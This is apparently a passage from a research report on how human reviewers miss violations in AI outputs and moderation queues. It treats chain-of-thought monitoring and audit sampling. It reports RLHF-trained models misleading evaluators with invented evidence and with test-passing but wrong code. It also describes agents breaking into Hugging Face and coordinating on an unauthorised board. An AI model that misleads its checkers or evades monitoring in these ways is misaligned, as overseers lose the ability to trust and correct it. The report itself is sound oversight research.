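Reviewers can also miss violations when a model's answers differ by language. An interviewee asked a model whether long phone use would affect his eyesight. In English, it sarcastically told him that he would ruin his eyes, and in Chinese it told him not to worry and to keep using the phone. A reviewer who reads only the English answer learns little about the Chinese one. If she reads a translation, she has to trust that the translator kept the tone, and the tone may be what breaks the rule.

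These interviews show which answers people find hard to judge, but not how many violations they miss. All the interviewees had a background in computer science and 15 were PhD students, so professional reviewers might find other things difficult.

### Why raters disagree

When nobody knows the correct verdicts, a project can still measure how far its reviewers agree. Weidinger and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement among raters with the disagreement we would expect if they rated at random:

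α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The Google reviewers had an alpha of 0.50 on the four-point scale, so they disagreed about half as much as random raters would. When the researchers reduced the scale to "broken" or "not broken", alpha was 0.47. Weidinger and colleagues consider this level of agreement reasonable and comparable to that in earlier red-team projects. However, alpha doesn't measure detection, because two reviewers who miss the same violation still count as agreeing.

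A third person stepped in only when two reviewers' ratings were at least two points apart, so disagreements between "probably broken" and "probably not broken" were left unresolved. Reviewers who struggled to follow a conversation might well choose these middle ratings, and the procedure would then tend to skip the conversations that most needed another reader.

Reviewers' written reasons show that some of them interpreted the instructions differently. They disagreed about whether a fictional story with harmful stereotypes broke the rule. They also disagreed about conversations in which the model followed the rule at first and broke it later, because some blamed the tester for tricking the model. Arbitrators usually weighed both sets of reasons and wrote their own.

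Other disagreements could be about values or about understanding. Reviewers from the group under attack more often flagged indirect references to their group and "positive" stereotypes. A reviewer from outside the group might miss an indirect reference, a failure of decoding, but would probably notice a positive stereotype and might just think it harmless. The overall gap between these reviewers may be smaller than the 45% versus 30% that Weidinger and colleagues give in their text. Their table gives 39% for outsiders, and 41% for hate speech and stereotypes separately, so 30% is probably a mistake.

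Neither Weidinger nor Alvarado Garcia measured how much disagreement came from differing values and how much from misunderstanding. A project could find out by having each reviewer summarise an answer before rating it. If two reviewers give the same summary but different ratings, they disagree about the rule or about what is harmful, and a clearer rule or an arbitrator might help. If their summaries differ, at least one has misunderstood the answer, and averaging their ratings would treat that mistake as a difference of opinion.

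Many newer projects rely less on people. Only eight of Alvarado Garcia's interviewees included any human evaluation, and most had no particular criteria for choosing raters. One paid anonymous online workers to check a classifier's results, and acknowledged that the workers might rush to earn money. Another used software first, then fixed rules, and finally "human eyes". Using a language model as the judge doesn't remove disagreement either, since one interviewee found that it could score the same prompt differently on different occasions.

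### Answers that people find convincing

A wrong answer can be easy to read and still hard to check. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, 2024) studied a cause of this, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether answers the model produced before and after this training were correct. The answers were either computer programs or responses to questions about long texts.

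Training made the answers more convincing but no more correct. People accepted wrong answers about the texts 24.1 percentage points more often and wrong programs 18.3 points more often, errors that would correspond to missed violations in policy review.

The models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. They had also learned to write programs that passed the tests people were likely to run, and some of these programs were harder to read. Reviewers missed more errors in the programs, possibly in part because of this difficulty, but we can't tell how much it contributed because the programs changed in other ways too. With the texts, the greater risk was that reviewers would think a coherent argument needed no further checking.

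Wen's results are two years old and come from models much weaker than today's. One response has been to train models to write answers that are easier for people to check. Other researchers have tested how well people judge AI output without retraining the models. Samuel Kaufman and colleagues (2026) found that programmers were poor and overconfident judges of AI-generated assertions, which are lines of code that state what should be true at some point in a program. *Looks Fine to Me*, by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), cites this finding and reports a test of programmers on complete pieces of code from an AI agent.

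### Programmers who missed an agent's mistakes

The experiment had 36 participants, aged 19 to 35. Six rated themselves beginners in Python programming, 23 intermediate and seven advanced. Each participant used the agent to write six short functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct function, one with a visible failure and one with a silent defect. The visible failure made an automatic check fail and came with a comment explaining the problem. The silent defect broke a written requirement but passed the check.

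Participants could read the requirements, edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They were told in the instructions that passing the automatic check didn't guarantee that the code was correct.

In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Running the example provided wouldn't necessarily reveal this. A participant could find the defect by reading the code or by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero.

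Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result, or 39%. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far the checking got in each case:

| Stage reached | Round 1 (36 cases) | Round 2 (35 cases) | Both rounds (71 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did more than the required automatic check | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| Tested a risk related to the task's requirements | 18 | 22 | 40 |
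| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from the evidence | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| Fixed it by this route | 9 | 17 | 26 |
| Fixed it by any route | 10 | 18 | 28 |

Most participants checked the agent's work, but often in ways that could not have found the defect. In 23 cases, they ran only a general check, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own work. In five others, they tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect. In another five, they produced evidence of the defect but misread it. A manager who counted how often reviewers opened the rules or ran a test would have rated many of these checks as satisfactory.

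Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they had fixed the defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix it (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement as 4 or 5 out of 5. If a company sent a second reviewer only the work rated 3 or lower, that reviewer would see nine of the 43 failures.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Some of the extra time is a result of detection, because someone who finds a defect also has to repair it and test the repair, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have fixed the rest. Participants who fixed the defect spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% for those who didn't. They may have been reading or thinking, but the typing data can't show which. Eye movements and heart measurements didn't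 reliably distinguish cases where the defect was fixed from cases where it wasn't.

People judged their own thoroughness somewhat better than their success. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated their thoroughness 0.93 points higher, out of 5, on the defect they fixed. But they gave the ratings afterwards, so finding that defect may have made them feel more thorough.

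After participants saw how their three first-round solutions had done, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. They were about as likely as before to do some extra checking, but once they had evidence of a defect, they recognised it in 19 of 20 cases, up from 11 of 15. Since everyone saw their results, the improvement could have come from practice as well as from the feedback. Participants fixed the defect in 8% of attempts at the hardest task and 75% at the easiest, but the improvement remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

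A visible failure may have made people more alert for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct function came in between. This would fit the evidence that people detect more targets when they have recently seen one. However, only six participants contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

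Half of the functions that passed the automatic check when the agent first wrote them had a silent defect, which is far more common than violations usually are in a moderation queue. Detection could therefore be even worse in a real queue because of the low-prevalence effect.

Checking code against written requirements is quite close to checking an item against a policy, closer than most of the laboratory tasks in earlier research. But the participants were students and other programmers who wanted to finish a task, and one said he would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. Dissanayake and colleagues also don't report how often participants wrongly "corrected" good code, so we can't calculate d′ or c.

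In the experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%. This doesn't show that difficulty caused the misses, because the researchers didn't vary how readable the code was. Perhaps understanding the code left beginners little attention for the requirements. They may equally have lacked the knowledge to think of a good test, or trusted the agent more. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to repeat the experiment with clear and confusing versions of the same code.

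### Scores for the legibility of reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before answering, in a text called the chain of thought, and reviewers can sometimes read it. If a person or another model can make sense of the text, a developer might find a plan to deceive the user there even when the answer looks harmless.

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, proposed two scores from 0 to 4. Legibility measures how well a person could follow the reasoning without help. Coverage measures how completely the text includes the steps a person would need to reach the answer. If someone asks in English for the longest side of a triangle and the model reasons in German, legibility is 0, because it is scored for a reader who knows only the language of the question. Coverage can still be 4. If the model writes only "I must compute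 sqrt(25) = 5", legibility is 4 and coverage is 2.

A language model assigns these scores by following written instructions. Emmons and colleagues tested the instructions by deliberately damaging good reasoning. They altered the solution to a chemistry problem by hand and revised the instructions until the scores matched their expectations. They then used software to encode other examples, translate them into an invented language or replace words with nonsense. Legibility scores fell from nearly 100% of the maximum to between 0 and 50%.

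Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the legibility of five models' reasoning on difficult problems between 97.3% and 99.9%. Alibaba's Qwen3 had the lowest score, which fell to 93.6% when a smaller Gemini model rated the same kind of material. If every imperfect text scored 3 out of 4, the lower score would mean that about one text in four was imperfect, rather than one in nine.

None of this measures how many violations a person would detect. No human reviewers took part in a detection test, and a model may easily follow a dense page of algebra that a tired person can't. The scores don't penalise length or wrong turns, so a text can get full marks and still take an hour to read. They also cover only problems that the model solved correctly, so the sample wasn't designed to contain bad reasoning for a reader to find. Emmons and colleagues present the scores as a low-effort way to notice that reasoning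 is becoming less readable, and the scores are probably useful for that.

Even if people gave the scores, they would be rating how well they thought they understood, and the programmers' confidence shows that people can think they understand and still miss a mistake. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) instead tested whether reasoning helped a reader. They gave weaker models longer and longer opening sections of a stronger model's reasoning and recorded how often the weaker models could finish the problem correctly. The average success rate is the stronger model's "transfer utility".

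They applied this to 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 models. The most accurate model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, solved 81% of the problems but ranked eleventh for transfer utility. Its reasoning was fairly concise and may have skipped steps that a weaker reader needed.

Roytburg and colleagues also asked weak models to judge whether reasoning was correct, which is more like review. The results depended on the subject:

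| Problems | Did more legible reasoning go with better judgements by the weak model? |
|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | Yes, with more detections and a larger share of flags that were right |
| Logic puzzles from law school entrance tests | Partly: a larger share of flags were right, but detection didn't improve |
| Graduate-level science | No, once the researchers allowed for length |

The table gives results for one of the weak models, on reasoning in which the researchers had inserted errors. They think the science results differed because the weak model didn't know the facts. A person can often check a line of algebra by redoing it, but can't check a claim about an enzyme just by reading carefully. A red-team reviewer checking an answer about poison gas probably has the same problem.

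Reasoning that is legible to a model could still be hard for a person to read. Transfer utility tended to be higher when the reasoning was longer. One model averaged 686 tokens (word fragments) and another averaged 5,716. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token and 255 words a minute, a person would need about two minutes to read the shorter reasoning and 17 to read the longer, and any mathematics would slow them down. Roytburg and colleagues say that legibility may differ for people, but they didn't test this.

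Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, want developers to publish five indicators, including a legibility score based on a standard rubric. Another of the five, the share of harmful behaviours that the monitoring system misses, is much closer to what a reviewer's manager needs to know. In their audit of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, each indicator was reported by at least one developer, but no developer reported all five.

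Recent disclosures are a good reason to keep the indicators separate. Google DeepMind considers its Gemini 4 Argon model harder to monitor than earlier ones, yet calls the model's chain of thought "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". OpenAI reported a substantial decrease in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, which can also complete many more tasks without writing out any reasoning. Even when the written reasoning is clear, a reviewer can't detect a violation in reasoning that the model didn't write down.

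### More text than people can read

Even clear text takes time to read. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, investigated the incident and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board.

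A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each item, roughly what a busy moderator spends on a post, would need about 583 hours to read everything once, or 73 eight-hour days without a break. A second independent reading, like the one Weidinger and colleagues used, would double the time. Thirty seconds is also optimistic for a file of code, and it leaves no time to go back to earlier messages.

Red teaming can produce even more. One of Alvarado Garcia's interviewees had helped run a competition with more than two million chats. Reviewing them at 30 seconds each would take one person over 16,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work.

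Seventy-three reviewers could read the agents' messages in a day, but each would see only about 960 of them. Dividing the messages this way works less well when a violation spans several of them. If one agent posts a password, another posts an address and a third uses both, three reviewers might each see something harmless. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues make the same point about conversations, where individually harmless steps can become harmful in combination. The reviewers would have to share notes, which takes more time and gives each of them more to remember.

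In practice, software has to select most of what people read. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said that its system for monitoring chains of thought would probably have caught the agents' activity if it had been running. Suppose such a system flagged 2% of the 70,000 items. One reviewer could read those 1,400 items in about 12 hours, but she would miss any violations in the other 68,600.

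## Audit sampling when reviewers miss violations

To estimate how many of the 68,600 messages that the software didn't flag contain violations, a company could have a reviewer read a random sample of them. Suppose she reads 600 and finds no violations. If she recognises every violation she reads, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of the unflagged messages contain one. If she misses 40% of violations, that limit rises to 0.83%.

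The risk of such misses is part of nonsampling risk. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish version of the international standard on audit sampling, defines this as the risk that an auditor reaches a wrong conclusion for any reason unrelated to sampling. The FRC, the UK's audit regulator, also gives misinterpreted evidence and unsuitable procedures as examples of this risk. For instance, asking customers to confirm the debts in a company's books is an unreliable way to find debts that the company left out.

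Auditors can calculate how much a larger sample reduces sampling risk, but they have no similar formula for nonsampling risk. The PCAOB's standard says that good planning, supervision and firm management can make it negligible. An appendix to an earlier version, still on the PCAOB website, assumed that this risk was negligible because of firms' quality controls. That assumption looks optimistic, given how often auditors and lawyers miss things in experiments.

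### Auditors under time pressure

Researchers have mostly tested how time pressure affects auditors' checking. Their results can't show whether documents that are hard to read have the same effect.

Braun (1994), in *The Effect of Time Pressure on Auditor Attention to Red Flags*, gave practising auditors material about a fictional client and varied their time pressure. Their main task was to test individual items in the accounts, but Braun also planted red flags, or signs of possible trouble, in the text and figures. Auditors under high time pressure were less likely to notice and understand these red flags. Their performance on red flags seemed to start falling at a lower level of pressure than their accuracy on the main task did, so a supervisor who checked only the main task might have thought the auditors were coping.

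Braun (2000), in *The effect of time pressure on auditor attention to qualitative aspects*, reports that auditors under time pressure concentrated on how often misstatements occurred and paid less attention to whether they suggested fraud. Such an auditor might count six unapproved payments without noticing that all six went to the same manager's brother. Looking for fraud was a secondary task in this experiment, but looking for violations is a moderator's main job, so the result probably applies better to violations she isn't specifically looking for, such as those missing from her short list.

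Mocadlo (2016), in *How Do Auditors Order Their Tasks*, gave experienced auditors from three accounting firms two tasks with a single time limit for both. One was to verify that a company had recorded its sales correctly, and the other was to test an accounting estimate, which required more judgement. The auditors tended to do the sales task first, and when they did, a shorter limit worsened their work on the estimate but not on the sales. Those who started with the estimate did worse on both tasks when time was short. Telling auditors that the estimate was high-risk didn't help.

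The auditors chose the order themselves, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Mocadlo's explanation is that auditors can do a judgement task superficially and still appear to have completed it, while a half-finished count is obvious. Similarly, a policy reviewer who is running late can transcribe a noisy clip properly, because her manager can verify the transcript, then check it only superficially against the rules and still mark the check as done.

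Time pressure may also do more harm when a task is complex. In *Time pressure, task complexity, and audit effectiveness* (2010), Bowrin and King gave 63 public accountants a simple and a complex task. According to Mocadlo, a shorter time limit lowered performance only on the complex task. But the accountants were listing possible tests and explanations, so the experiment didn't measure how many errors they would detect.

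*The Effects of Multitasking on Auditors' Judgment Quality* (Mullis and Hatfield, 2018) measured detection and found that auditors who had just been multitasking caught fewer planted errors. An earlier dissertation on the same research, *The lingering effects of multi-tasking on auditors' judgment quality* (2015), reports that the auditors particularly missed conceptual errors, and that a treatment designed to improve their mood reduced the drop in detection. Missing a conceptual error, like missing a grammatical error in proofreading, is closer to a failure of checking than of decoding. Mullis and Hatfield based their prediction on ego depletion, the theory that using self-control leaves people with less of it. Large replications have found little or no ego depletion, so the theory may not explain the result even if the result is sound.

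*The Effects of Time Pressure on Belief Revision in Accounting* (Pietsch and Messier, 2017) reviews research in which judgement improves as time pressure rises from low to moderate and worsens when it becomes high. In one of these experiments, pressure helped auditors ignore irrelevant information. The review also cites a 2004 experiment by Paul Coram and colleagues in which auditors under time pressure apparently failed to test every item in a sample, but only when they thought the risk was low. An auditor who records an untested item as clean will miss any violation in it.

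It is harder to tell whether auditors miss more during their busiest months. López and Peters (2012), in *The Effect of Workload Compression on Audit Quality*, analysed 8,384 sets of annual accounts from 2006 to 2009. Companies with a December year-end, whose audits fall in the busy season, had larger abnormal accruals, which are accounting adjustments to profit that look unusual for the company and may indicate manipulation. The difference was greater when more of the auditor's other clients had the same year-end. Whitehouse (2016) describes a later study in which companies were more likely to correct their published accounts if their auditors had a heavy workload. These corrections are closer to a measure of missed errors, because an auditor had already approved the accounts.

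However, *The effect of changing fiscal year-ends on audit fees and audit quality* reports no difference in audit quality when companies moved their year-end into or out of the busy period. This comparison controls better for permanent differences between companies, though companies that change their year-end may be unusual. None of these researchers knew which misstatements an auditor had looked at and missed, so the busy-season evidence is much weaker than the evidence from experiments with planted errors.

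### How much lawyers miss

Lawyers in a large lawsuit may have to search millions of emails for the ones they must give the other side. They call the detection rate "recall". Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack calculated it for human reviewers in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery* (2011), using data from a public exercise in which law students and professional reviewers searched for documents on five topics. On average, the reviewers found 59% of the relevant documents, and only 32% of the documents they flagged were relevant. Recall ranged from 25% to 80% across topics.

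Senior lawyers had settled the verdicts that participants in the exercise disputed, but some undisputed verdicts could still have been wrong. Grossman and Cormack attributed most of the reviewers' mistakes to carelessness rather than to documents whose relevance was debatable. They didn't compare easy and difficult text, so we can't say how much cognitive load contributed. But a detection rate of 60% is realistic for people who review documents for a living.

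For *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (2010), Herbert Roitblat, Anne Kershaw and Patrick Oot had two new teams re-review 5,000 documents from a finished case. The teams flagged only 49% and 54% of the documents that the original lawyers had flagged. Some of the original flags may have been wrong, so the teams didn't necessarily miss the rest.

Legal teams use software to choose which documents people read first. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *TAR on Social Media*, tried this on 115,737 Wikipedia comments and 61,232 exchanges from the website ASKfm, aiming to find 80% of the violations. They estimate that review cost 20% to 55% less when the software chose its own training examples than when it learned from a random sample. On average, both methods cost less than having people read a random 80% of the items.

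These estimates assume that reviewers recognise every violation they read. If reviewers recognise only 60%, reading a random 80% of the items would find 48% of the violations, and reading everything once would find 60%. Better software could show reviewers more violations sooner, but one round of review still couldn't reach the 80% target.

### Measuring detection with seeded items

A company can measure how much background noise reduces detection by playing the same violations clean to some reviewers and noisy to others. It could take 20 recordings of threats, have experts agree on a verdict for each, and add traffic noise to a copy of each recording. Half of the reviewers would hear recordings 1 to 10 clean and 11 to 20 noisy, and the other half would hear the reverse. This arrangement, called counterbalancing, prevents a difference between the two sets of threats from looking like an effect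 of noise, and nobody hears the same threat twice.

The company should add clean and noisy versions of acceptable recordings in the same way. Without them, it can't tell whether noise made reviewers worse at recognising threats (a lower d′) or just less willing to flag recordings (a higher c). Reviewers might also learn that an unusually noisy clip is probably a planted threat.

The number of seeded violations depends on how large a fall the company wants to be able to detect. A standard formula for the number in each condition is:

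n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)] / (s₁ − s₂)²

Here s₁ and s₂ are the detection rates for clear and noisy items. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that isn't real to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). Detecting a fall from 85% to 70% requires about 118 seeded violations per condition. Detecting a fall half as large, to 77.5%, would require about 420.

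Twelve reviewers who each heard ten threats in each form would provide 120 judgements per condition, which seems to be enough. But the formula treats every judgement as independent, and some reviewers will cope with noise much better than others. In the worst case, when a reviewer's results on clean clips say nothing about her results on noisy ones, the company has to multiply n by:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

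Here m is the number of seeded violations each reviewer judges in each condition, and ρ measures how similar one reviewer's results are to each other. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.05 (an invented value), the company needs about 171 judgements per condition, or 18 reviewers. With only nine reviewers, each must judge about 40 violations per condition, so recruiting more reviewers is usually more efficient than giving each one more items. The company should also use more than 20 recordings if it can, in case those 20 are unusually easy or hard to understand through noise.

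Seeded items can make reviewers look better at catching violations than they are. People miss fewer violations when violations are common, and adding 20 threats to a day's queue of 1,000 items would raise prevalence by about two percentage points. Spreading them over 20 working days would raise it by only 0.1 points. Companies also tend to seed violations that someone has already caught, which are probably easier to catch than those that everyone missed.

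### What two reviewers both miss

A company can also estimate missed violations by having two people review the same real items independently. Suppose an expert confirms that every flag is correct. Reviewer A finds 40 violations and reviewer B finds 35, including 28 that A also found, so together they find 47.

B found 28 of A's 40 violations, or 70%. If she finds 70% of violations in general, her 35 must be 70% of the total, which makes the total 50:

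estimated total = (A's finds × B's finds) / finds in common = (40 × 35) / 28 = 50

The two reviewers therefore missed an estimated three violations. Ecologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. They mark the fish they catch, put them back, and see what share of the next catch has marks.

The estimate is right only if B is as good at finding the violations A missed as the ones A found. B usually isn't, because a recording too noisy for A is probably hard for B as well. In the following invented example, there are 100 violations, and each reviewer detects 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. The numbers are averages, so some are fractions.

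| Violations | True total | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 45 | 45 | 40.5 | 50 |
| Hard | 50 | 15 | 15 | 4.5 | 50 |
| All together | 100 | 60 | 60 | 45 | 80 |

Between them, A and B find 75 violations. The company would estimate that they missed five, when they actually missed 25. It would also estimate each reviewer's detection rate at 75% (45 out of 60), when the true rate is 60%.

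The company would get the right total if it applied the formula to easy and hard items separately, assuming it could sort them correctly. But the estimate for hard items depends on only four or five violations that both reviewers found, so chance could easily make it much too high or too low.

Shared difficulty also makes a second reviewer less useful. If misses were independent, two reviewers who each catch 60% of violations would together catch 84%. In this example, they catch 75%.

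The estimate leaves out violations in any item that neither reviewer can decode. Suppose the first example had ten more violations, all in recordings that neither reviewer could understand. The estimate would still be 50, but the true total would be 60 and the reviewers would have missed 13.

The estimate will also be too low if B can see A's verdicts and copies them. It can be too high if the reviewers have different strengths. If A understands Moroccan Arabic and B understands Egyptian Arabic, they may find few violations in common even though together they find nearly all of them.

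### Correcting the measured rate

Once a company knows how often its reviewers miss violations and wrongly flag acceptable items, it can correct its estimate of prevalence. Let p be the true share of violations, q the share of items that reviewers flag, s their detection rate and f their false-flag rate. The flagged items are a mixture of detected violations and false flags:

q = p × s + (1 − p) × f

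Solving for p gives:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen proposed this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. If reviewers flag 2% of items, with a false-flag rate of 0.5% and a detection rate of 60%, the true share of violations is (2 − 0.5) / (60 − 0.5), or about 2.5%.

At this rate, 10,000 items contain about 252 violations. Reviewers detect 151 of them, miss 101 and wrongly flag 49 acceptable items. The uncorrected figure of 2% is fairly close to the true rate only because the false flags partly offset the misses. If the detection rate were 30%, the same 2% would imply a true rate of 5.1%.

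When violations are rare, the estimate is very sensitive to the false-flag rate, f. If f were 1% rather than 0.5%, the estimate would fall from 2.5% to 1.7%, and if f were 2%, it would be zero. A company can avoid this problem by having an expert check every flag and remove the false ones, then dividing the share of the sample confirmed as violations by s.

The company also has to allow for uncertainty in s, the reviewers' true detection rate. If reviewers catch about 60% of 118 seeded violations, s could plausibly be from 51% to 69%. The estimated share of violations would then range from 2.2% to 3.0%, even if the company knew q and f exactly.

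Auditors could make a similar correction to amounts of money. In an example in the PCAOB's standard, an auditor can tolerate $50,000 of misstatement in a $1 million balance, and he estimates from his sample that there is $10,000. The PCAOB says he may be reasonably assured that the true misstatement is unlikely to exceed the limit. If he recognises only 60% of misstatements, the estimate rises to about $16,700, which is well below the limit. But if his original estimate were $35,000, the corrected figure would be about $58,300, which is above it. This assumes that the misstatements he misses are about as large as the ones he finds.

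### A sample with no violations

If a reviewer finds no violations in 600 items, the corrected best estimate is zero whatever her detection rate is. The company instead needs an upper bound, which is the highest share of violations reasonably compatible with that result.

If 0.5% of items were violations and the reviewer recognised all of them, she would have only about a 5% chance of finding none in 600. This makes 0.5% the 95% upper bound. If she recognised only 60%, her chance of finding none would be about 16%, so a clean sample would be much weaker evidence. The general formula, when there are no false flags, is:

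upper bound = [1 − 0.05^(1/n)] / s

The n is now the number of items in the sample. A good approximation is 3 / (n × s).

| Detection rate | Upper bound after 600 clean items | Clean items needed for a bound of 0.50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50% | 600 |
| 60% | 0.83% | about 1,000 |
| 30% | 1.66% | about 2,000 |

A reviewer who misses 40% of violations has to read about 1,000 items to provide as much assurance as a perfect reviewer provides with 600. She may need to read more if the company is unsure of her detection rate. If the company assumes the lowest plausible rate, 51%, and she finds no violations in 600 items, the upper bound on the violation rate is 0.98%.

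Auditors often use smaller samples and tolerate higher rates. The PCAOB's standard suggests that an auditor who wants to rely heavily on a control, such as a required approval, might accept deviations in 5% of cases or fewer. If he examines 60 payments and finds no deviations, the upper bound on the deviation rate is 4.9%, just within the limit. If he recognises only 60% of deviations, the upper bound rises to 8.1%.

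### Easy and hard items

A single detection rate can be misleading when some items are much harder than others. Suppose again that reviewers detect 90% of easy violations and 30% of hard ones. If half of the violations are hard, the overall detection rate is:

s = (0.5 × 90%) + (0.5 × 30%) = 60%

The overall detection rate should weight the rates for easy and hard violations by their shares of all violations, which may differ greatly from the shares of easy and hard posts in the queue. If people who break the rules garble their posts to get past a filter, hard posts could make up a tenth of the queue but half of the violations. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of easy violations and 30% of hard ones. A company that made a tenth of its test violations hard, to match the queue, would measure a detection rate of 84% when the real one was 60%. If it then used 84% to correct its figures, it would underestimate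 the number of violations by nearly 30%.

The company can avoid this by sampling easy and hard items separately, a method called stratified sampling. The company measures detection in each group, corrects each group's estimate, and combines the estimates, weighted by each group's share of the queue. The PCAOB's standard lets auditors divide items into groups of similar items, for example by value, mainly so that they can use smaller samples. The company would group items by how hard they are to decode.

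Suppose a queue contains 9,000 easy items and 1,000 hard ones, with 100 violations in each group, so the true share of violations is 2%. If reviewers read the whole queue and found 90 of the easy violations and 30 of the hard ones, the uncorrected estimate would be 1.2%.

An ordinary random sample of 1,000 items would contain about 100 hard items, in which reviewers would find only about three violations. If the company instead sampled 500 easy and 500 hard items, reviewers would find about five violations in the easy group and 15 in the hard one:

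| | Easy items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|
| Items sampled | 500 | 500 |
| Violations found | 5 | 15 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 30% |
| Corrected share of violations | 1.1% | 10% |
| Share of the queue | 90% | 10% |

Weighting 1.1% and 10% by the groups' shares of the queue gives the correct answer, 2%. The estimate for hard items is also less affected by chance because it depends on 15 violations rather than three. The estimate for easy items becomes less reliable, so a company shouldn't sample hard items so heavily that it learns almost nothing about the easy ones.

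The company should classify items by difficulty before anyone looks for violations, preferably using something it can measure, such as the noise level of a recording. If reviewers decide which items were hard, they may call an item easy because they missed the violation in it.

### Items that nobody can read

If a group of items is completely unreadable, its detection rate is zero. Correction is then impossible because the formula would divide by zero, and a larger sample would only add more unreadable items.

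If reviewers skip unreadable messages, the audit's result applies only to readable ones. Suppose 30 of the 600 sampled messages are unreadable and the other 570 contain no violations. If the company drops the 30, the upper bound rises only slightly, from 0.50% to 0.52%. If it replaces them with 30 readable messages that also contain no violations, the bound stays at 0.50%. But if all 30 unreadable messages were violations, the true violation rate in the original sample would be 5%.

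Recording unreadable items as acceptable is worse still, because the company would then count items nobody had checked as evidence that violations are rare. A separate "unreadable" verdict would let it report that violations make up between 0% of the sample, if all 30 unreadable items are acceptable, and 5%, if none are.

The PCAOB's standard has a sensible rule for a similar problem, when an auditor can't examine some items, for instance because the supporting documents are missing. The auditor considers whether his conclusion would change if he treated every such item as misstated. He should look for other evidence if it would, but otherwise doesn't need to examine the items. A company that could tolerate violations in 6% of messages might therefore leave the 30 unreadable ones unexamined, while a company with a limit of 1% would need to find better copies or someone who could decode them.

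The standard also tells auditors to consider why they couldn't examine an item, including whether the reason suggests fraud. Platforms have a similar reason to investigate unreadable posts. If the share of these posts rises soon after a platform introduces a new filter, some people may be garbling their posts to avoid it. The posts reviewers skip could then contain more violations than the ones they read.

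## What training can offset

Training can't help a reviewer read a message that nobody can decode, but many items are hard only because they are unfamiliar. A moderator who is new to Moroccan Arabic may have to work at every sentence, while a colleague who has read such posts for a year does not. If practice makes decoding easier, it could leave a reviewer more attention for the policy, even if she learns nothing new about the rules.

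### When decoding becomes automatic

Psychologists call a mental process automatic when it is quick and needs little attention or control, as reading familiar words is for most adults. Shiffrin and Schneider (1977), in *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing*, argued that a search becomes automatic with practice if the signs keep the same meaning.

In one of their experiments, four people looked for any of four consonants in a rapid series of displays, each lasting a fifth of a second. The targets always came from one half of the alphabet and the other letters from the other half. Over 1,500 trials, the participants' detection rate rose from just over 50% to about 90%, and their false alarm rate fell from about 12% to 3%. This raises d′, a measure of how well they told targets from other letters, from about 1.2 to 3.2. They also reported having stopped rehearsing the targets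 in their heads.

The experimenters then swapped the two halves of the alphabet. Detection became worse than it had been before any practice. People needed about 2,100 trials to get back to 90%, compared with about 900 the first time.

Practice helps much less when a letter can be a target on one trial and a distractor on the next. *Automatic/Control Processing and Attention* (Schneider, Dumais and Shiffrin, 1982) describes an experiment in which letters switched roles this way. Each extra letter people held in memory added 36.8 milliseconds to their response time in the first five days and 36.0 milliseconds after nearly a month. When targets stayed the same, a month of practice cut the added time per letter from 28 to 19 milliseconds.

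Automatic search also seems to leave capacity for other work. People could search for consistent targets while doing a second search whose targets kept changing, with no noticeable loss on either. When the targets kept changing in both searches, people did 10 to 15% worse on each than when they did that search alone, even after long training.

### Whether easier decoding improves decisions

These experiments show that people can do two searches at once, but a reviewer also has to make a decision based on what she finds. Gonzalez and Thomas (2008), in *Effects of Automatic Detection on Dynamic Decision Making*, studied a task closer to this, using a simulated radar screen. Seven students looked for target letters or digits among moving symbols. When they found one, they read up to four sensors and applied a numerical rule to decide whether to ignore the aircraft it represented, fire guns or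 launch a missile. The rule stayed the same, but the readings changed every time.

When the search was most demanding, the students decided correctly 75.8% of the time if the targets were consistent and 53.2% if they varied. Gonzalez and Thomas think consistent targets freed attention for the decision. In some sessions the students also had to count tones, which worsened their decisions only when targets varied. This suggests that the benefit didn't come just from finding targets sooner.

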